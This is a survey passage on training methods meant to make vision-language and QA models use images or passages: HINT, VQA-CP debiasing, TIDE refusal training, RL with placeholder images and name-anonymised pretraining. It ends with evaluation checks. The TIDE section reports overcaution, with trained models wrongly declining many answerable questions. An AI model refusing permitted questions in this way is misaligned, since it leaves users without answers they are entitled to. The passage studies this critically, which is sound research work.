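Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, in *Taking a HINT*, try to make a network rely on the same parts of an image as people do. They use the human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected, which cover about 6% of the VQA data. For each region of an image, they use gradients to measure its importance to the network's score for the correct answer. The training then penalises every pair of regions that the network and people rank in a different order:

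loss = Σ |importance of region r′ − importance of region r| + λ × ordinary loss

The penalty is a sum over the wrongly ordered pairs. Applying it to the gradients raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying it to the network's attention weights instead gave 39.37%, no better than ordinary training. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the later layers can ignore a region even if it has a high attention weight.

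However, the rank correlation between the network and people rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, which seems too little to explain a gain of seven points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a better explanation by using the method to train networks to rely on regions that people had considered irrelevant, or on random ones. They did the same with a similar method called SCR.

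| Regions used as guidance | HINT on VQA-CP | SCR on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human maps were therefore unnecessary for the gain. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra penalty disrupts training enough to make the network forget which answers are common. In support of this, HINT reduced training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. They then tried a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

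Guidance toward the relevant regions had a small effect on what the networks used. For 30% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three most relevant, a higher share than with irrelevant or random guidance. But this did not lead to more correct answers, and in the other 70% of cases the network still relied mainly on something else.

### Gains from avoiding the common answer

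If useless guidance improves the score on VQA-CP, other methods' gains may have the same cause. Niu and colleagues collected results by type of answer. All the methods below start from the same network, and the last column gives accuracy on VQA v2, where the common answers are the same in the training and test sets.

| Method | VQA-CP | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
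| Ordinary training | 39.7% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| Adversary | 41.2% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 67.1% | 17.5% | 39.6% | – |
| HINT | 46.7% | 67.3% | 10.6% | 45.9% | 63.4% |
| Learned mixin | 48.8% | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Subtraction | 53.6% | 91.2% | 13.0% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| MUTANT (generated examples) | 61.7% | 88.9% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 62.6% |

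All the methods except MUTANT improved mainly on yes/no questions. Only one of these raised accuracy on the "other" questions, by about a point. In the original VQA experiments, the image had helped most on "other" questions, so a method that taught a network to use the image should have raised accuracy on them.

The network with ordinary training scored 42% on yes/no questions, worse than chance, because the test set reverses the common answers. For example, Cadene and colleagues report that the answer to "is this person skiing" is mostly "yes" in training and mostly "no" in the test. A model trained with RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. They suggest that it looked for skis, but it could also have got much the same result by avoiding the common training answer.

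A separate result from Niu and colleagues makes this explanation more likely. Their best version of subtraction scored 90.6% on the yes/no questions in the VQA-CP test set, but only 66.2% on new yes/no questions whose answers followed the same distribution as the training data. A model that answered from the image should do about equally well on both. The 24-point advantage on the reversed answers suggests that the method often rejects the common answer even when it is correct.

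In 2020, Damien Teney and colleagues found that many methods tested on VQA-CP rely on the test set reversing the common answers, and that random answers could beat the best published results on some types of question. They also objected to researchers choosing settings on the test set, and to retraining a model on VQA v2 before reporting its accuracy on ordinary data. Because the retrained model is different from the one that did well on VQA-CP, the two scores do not show what a single model can do.

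### Teaching a model to decline

More recent work addresses large vision-language models, which often describe images they have not received. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues proposed TIDE, which trains a model to decline to answer when the image does not support the question. They argue that ordinary training never includes a missing or mismatched image, so nothing discourages the model from answering as if it had the right one.

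TIDE has two stages. The first trains the component that passes image information to the language model. It compares each question with its correct image and several wrong ones, and rewards a closer match with the correct image. In the second stage, the language model sees each question four times:

- With the correct image, where it should answer
- With a blank image, where it should point out that the image is blank
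- With a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, where it should decline
- With a wrong image from a different field, where it should also decline

Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model which ignores the image cannot minimise the ordinary loss combined with a loss based on this kind of comparison:

advantage of image v = log p(answer | question, v) − log p(answer | question, no image)

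comparison loss = −log [exp(advantage of the correct image) / Σ exp(advantage of each image)]

If a model ignores the image, every image has the same advantage, so with five images the loss can never fall below log 5. But the proof does not cover TIDE itself, which compares internal representations of the question and image instead of answer probabilities. Training a model on the loss in the proof hardly changed the rate of unsupported answers. The evidence for TIDE therefore comes from its test results.

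They applied it to ten models, some more than once with different random starting points, for a total of 15 runs. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45.0–88.2% of the questions with blank or wrong images, and afterwards to 2.9–18.1%. The table shows the average of four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
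| Wrong, different field | Unsupported answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Unsupported answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

This training also makes the models decline more questions they should answer. In the four Qwen runs, the models declined 3.5% to 25.0% of these questions, and the runs with the fewest unsupported answers had the most wrong refusals. One InternVL3-8B run had the lowest rate of unsupported answers in the experiment, 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the questions with correct images, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

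A language model judged the responses using captions of the images. People who checked a sample found that it labeled too many answers as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only the second stage:

| Training examples | Unsupported answers | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
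| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Further training on only correct images made the problem much worse. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%, so the training may have done harm partly by teaching the model to give short answers with no caveats. Training with blank images taught the model to recognise blank images but not wrong ones. Examples with unanswerable questions also helped little, so the model seems to need practice with mismatched images.

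TIDE mainly makes a model better at noticing an unsuitable image. In the four Qwen runs, accuracy with the correct image was 45.7–52.6%, compared with 47.0% before TIDE, which is little sign that the model got better at reading images. The rate of unsupported answers also stayed high for wrong images from the same field, which suggests that the model often checks the general kind of image but not the details. A separate program that blocks mismatched images reduced unsupported answers on this model about as much as TIDE did, but left it with fewer correct answers.

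### Reinforcement learning with and without images

Developers now often improve vision-language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to a question and the training reinforces the correct ones. Ye and colleagues tested whether the resulting gains on questions about images come from better visual perception. They trained some versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the diagrams and others without them, then tested every version with the diagrams.

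| Training | Accuracy with diagrams | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – | – |
| With diagrams | 41.3% | 23.8 points | 100% |
| No images | 31.2% | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Grey rectangles instead of diagrams | 30.0% | 12.5 points | 52% |

More than half of the gain required no diagrams during training. For the larger 7B model, training with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams produced 78% of the full gain. The models still needed the diagrams at test time, since no version gained more than about four points without them. Someone who tested the finished model only by removing the image would therefore have wrongly concluded that it had learned from images.

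Training with real images can make a model worse at reading them. In two longer runs, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, but the model got worse at a separate test in which it had to read the coordinates of a named point from two versions of a plot. The share of pairs it got entirely right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model could not answer without looking at the image. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first version of the plot and (6, −1) in the second, so a model can't infer the answer from the wording. They trained the 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20.

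Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. It was zero when grey rectangles replaced the images at test time, and training on grey rectangles produced almost none of the improvement. Adding a caption to the training prompts that let the model work out the answer without the image reduced the gain over the first 30 steps from 32.3 points to 12.0, even though the images and rewards were the same.

These results are strong evidence that training questions must require the image if the model is to learn from it. It is less clear how far the skill extends. The model improved on other tests with coordinate plots, but its scores on tests in other visual formats changed by at most about five points. Training only on plots also reduced its accuracy on a broad set of ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the improvement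 on plots.

### Training on text without names

When a model answers questions about text without using the passage, it often relies mainly on parametric knowledge. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model from acquiring this knowledge. They replace names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, using the same label for a name throughout a document, and train a language model from scratch on the result. At test time, they replace the names in the question and passage in the same way and restore them in the answer. Hermann and colleagues had hidden names in the CNN questions for the same reason, but not in the general text from which a model first learns language.

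The table compares pairs of models with 1.7 billion parameters on SQuAD. The two models in each pair had the same design and amount of training text, and both received further training on SQuAD.

| Training text | No passage, ordinary | No passage, anonymised | With passage, ordinary | With passage, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion tokens | 33.4% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| 10 billion tokens | 24.7% | 1.1% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
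| 20 billion tokens | 27.5% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 56.7% |

The scores without the passage are weaker evidence than they appear, because the anonymised model also receives anonymised questions. Without a document, nobody could say when PERSON1 was born, so the model would score very low even if it had stored some facts.

The scores with the passage are more informative, because the anonymised models did 4–7 points better. When the models answered from passages found by a search program, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20–25% in this setting, which fits these two datasets, but the gain on the fact-checking dataset FEVER was only about 6%.

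All these models are very small and were trained on far less text than current ones. Even the best score with the passage, 59.8%, is low for SQuAD. The results show that hiding names can help a weak model use a passage, but a strong model may already use it well enough to gain little. An anonymised model is also of little use for questions about real people or places unless someone supplies a document.

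### How to judge a training method

Someone considering one of these methods should test whether the trained model uses the source more, and what it has lost in exchange. Four checks cover most of the problems above:

1. **Use a shift that the developers did not plan for.** Choose all settings before looking at the test results. A method developed on VQA-CP should also work when the common answers stay the same, and on pairs of images that give different answers to the same question.
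2. **Test the same model on ordinary data.** Retraining it first would hide the cost. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, because a model that has learned to use images should not need to do much worse there.
3. **Remove the source, both from the test and from the training.** Besides the usual blind test, train a second model without the source to see whether the improvement came from learning to use it.
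4. **Replace the special ingredient with a useless one.** If the method relies on human attention maps, for example, try random maps.

The auditor should report refusals separately in each check, because a model that has learned to decline may also decline many questions when the source is present. The clearest sign of success is that, on data the method was not designed for, the model answers more accurately with the source and does not wrongly decline more questions.
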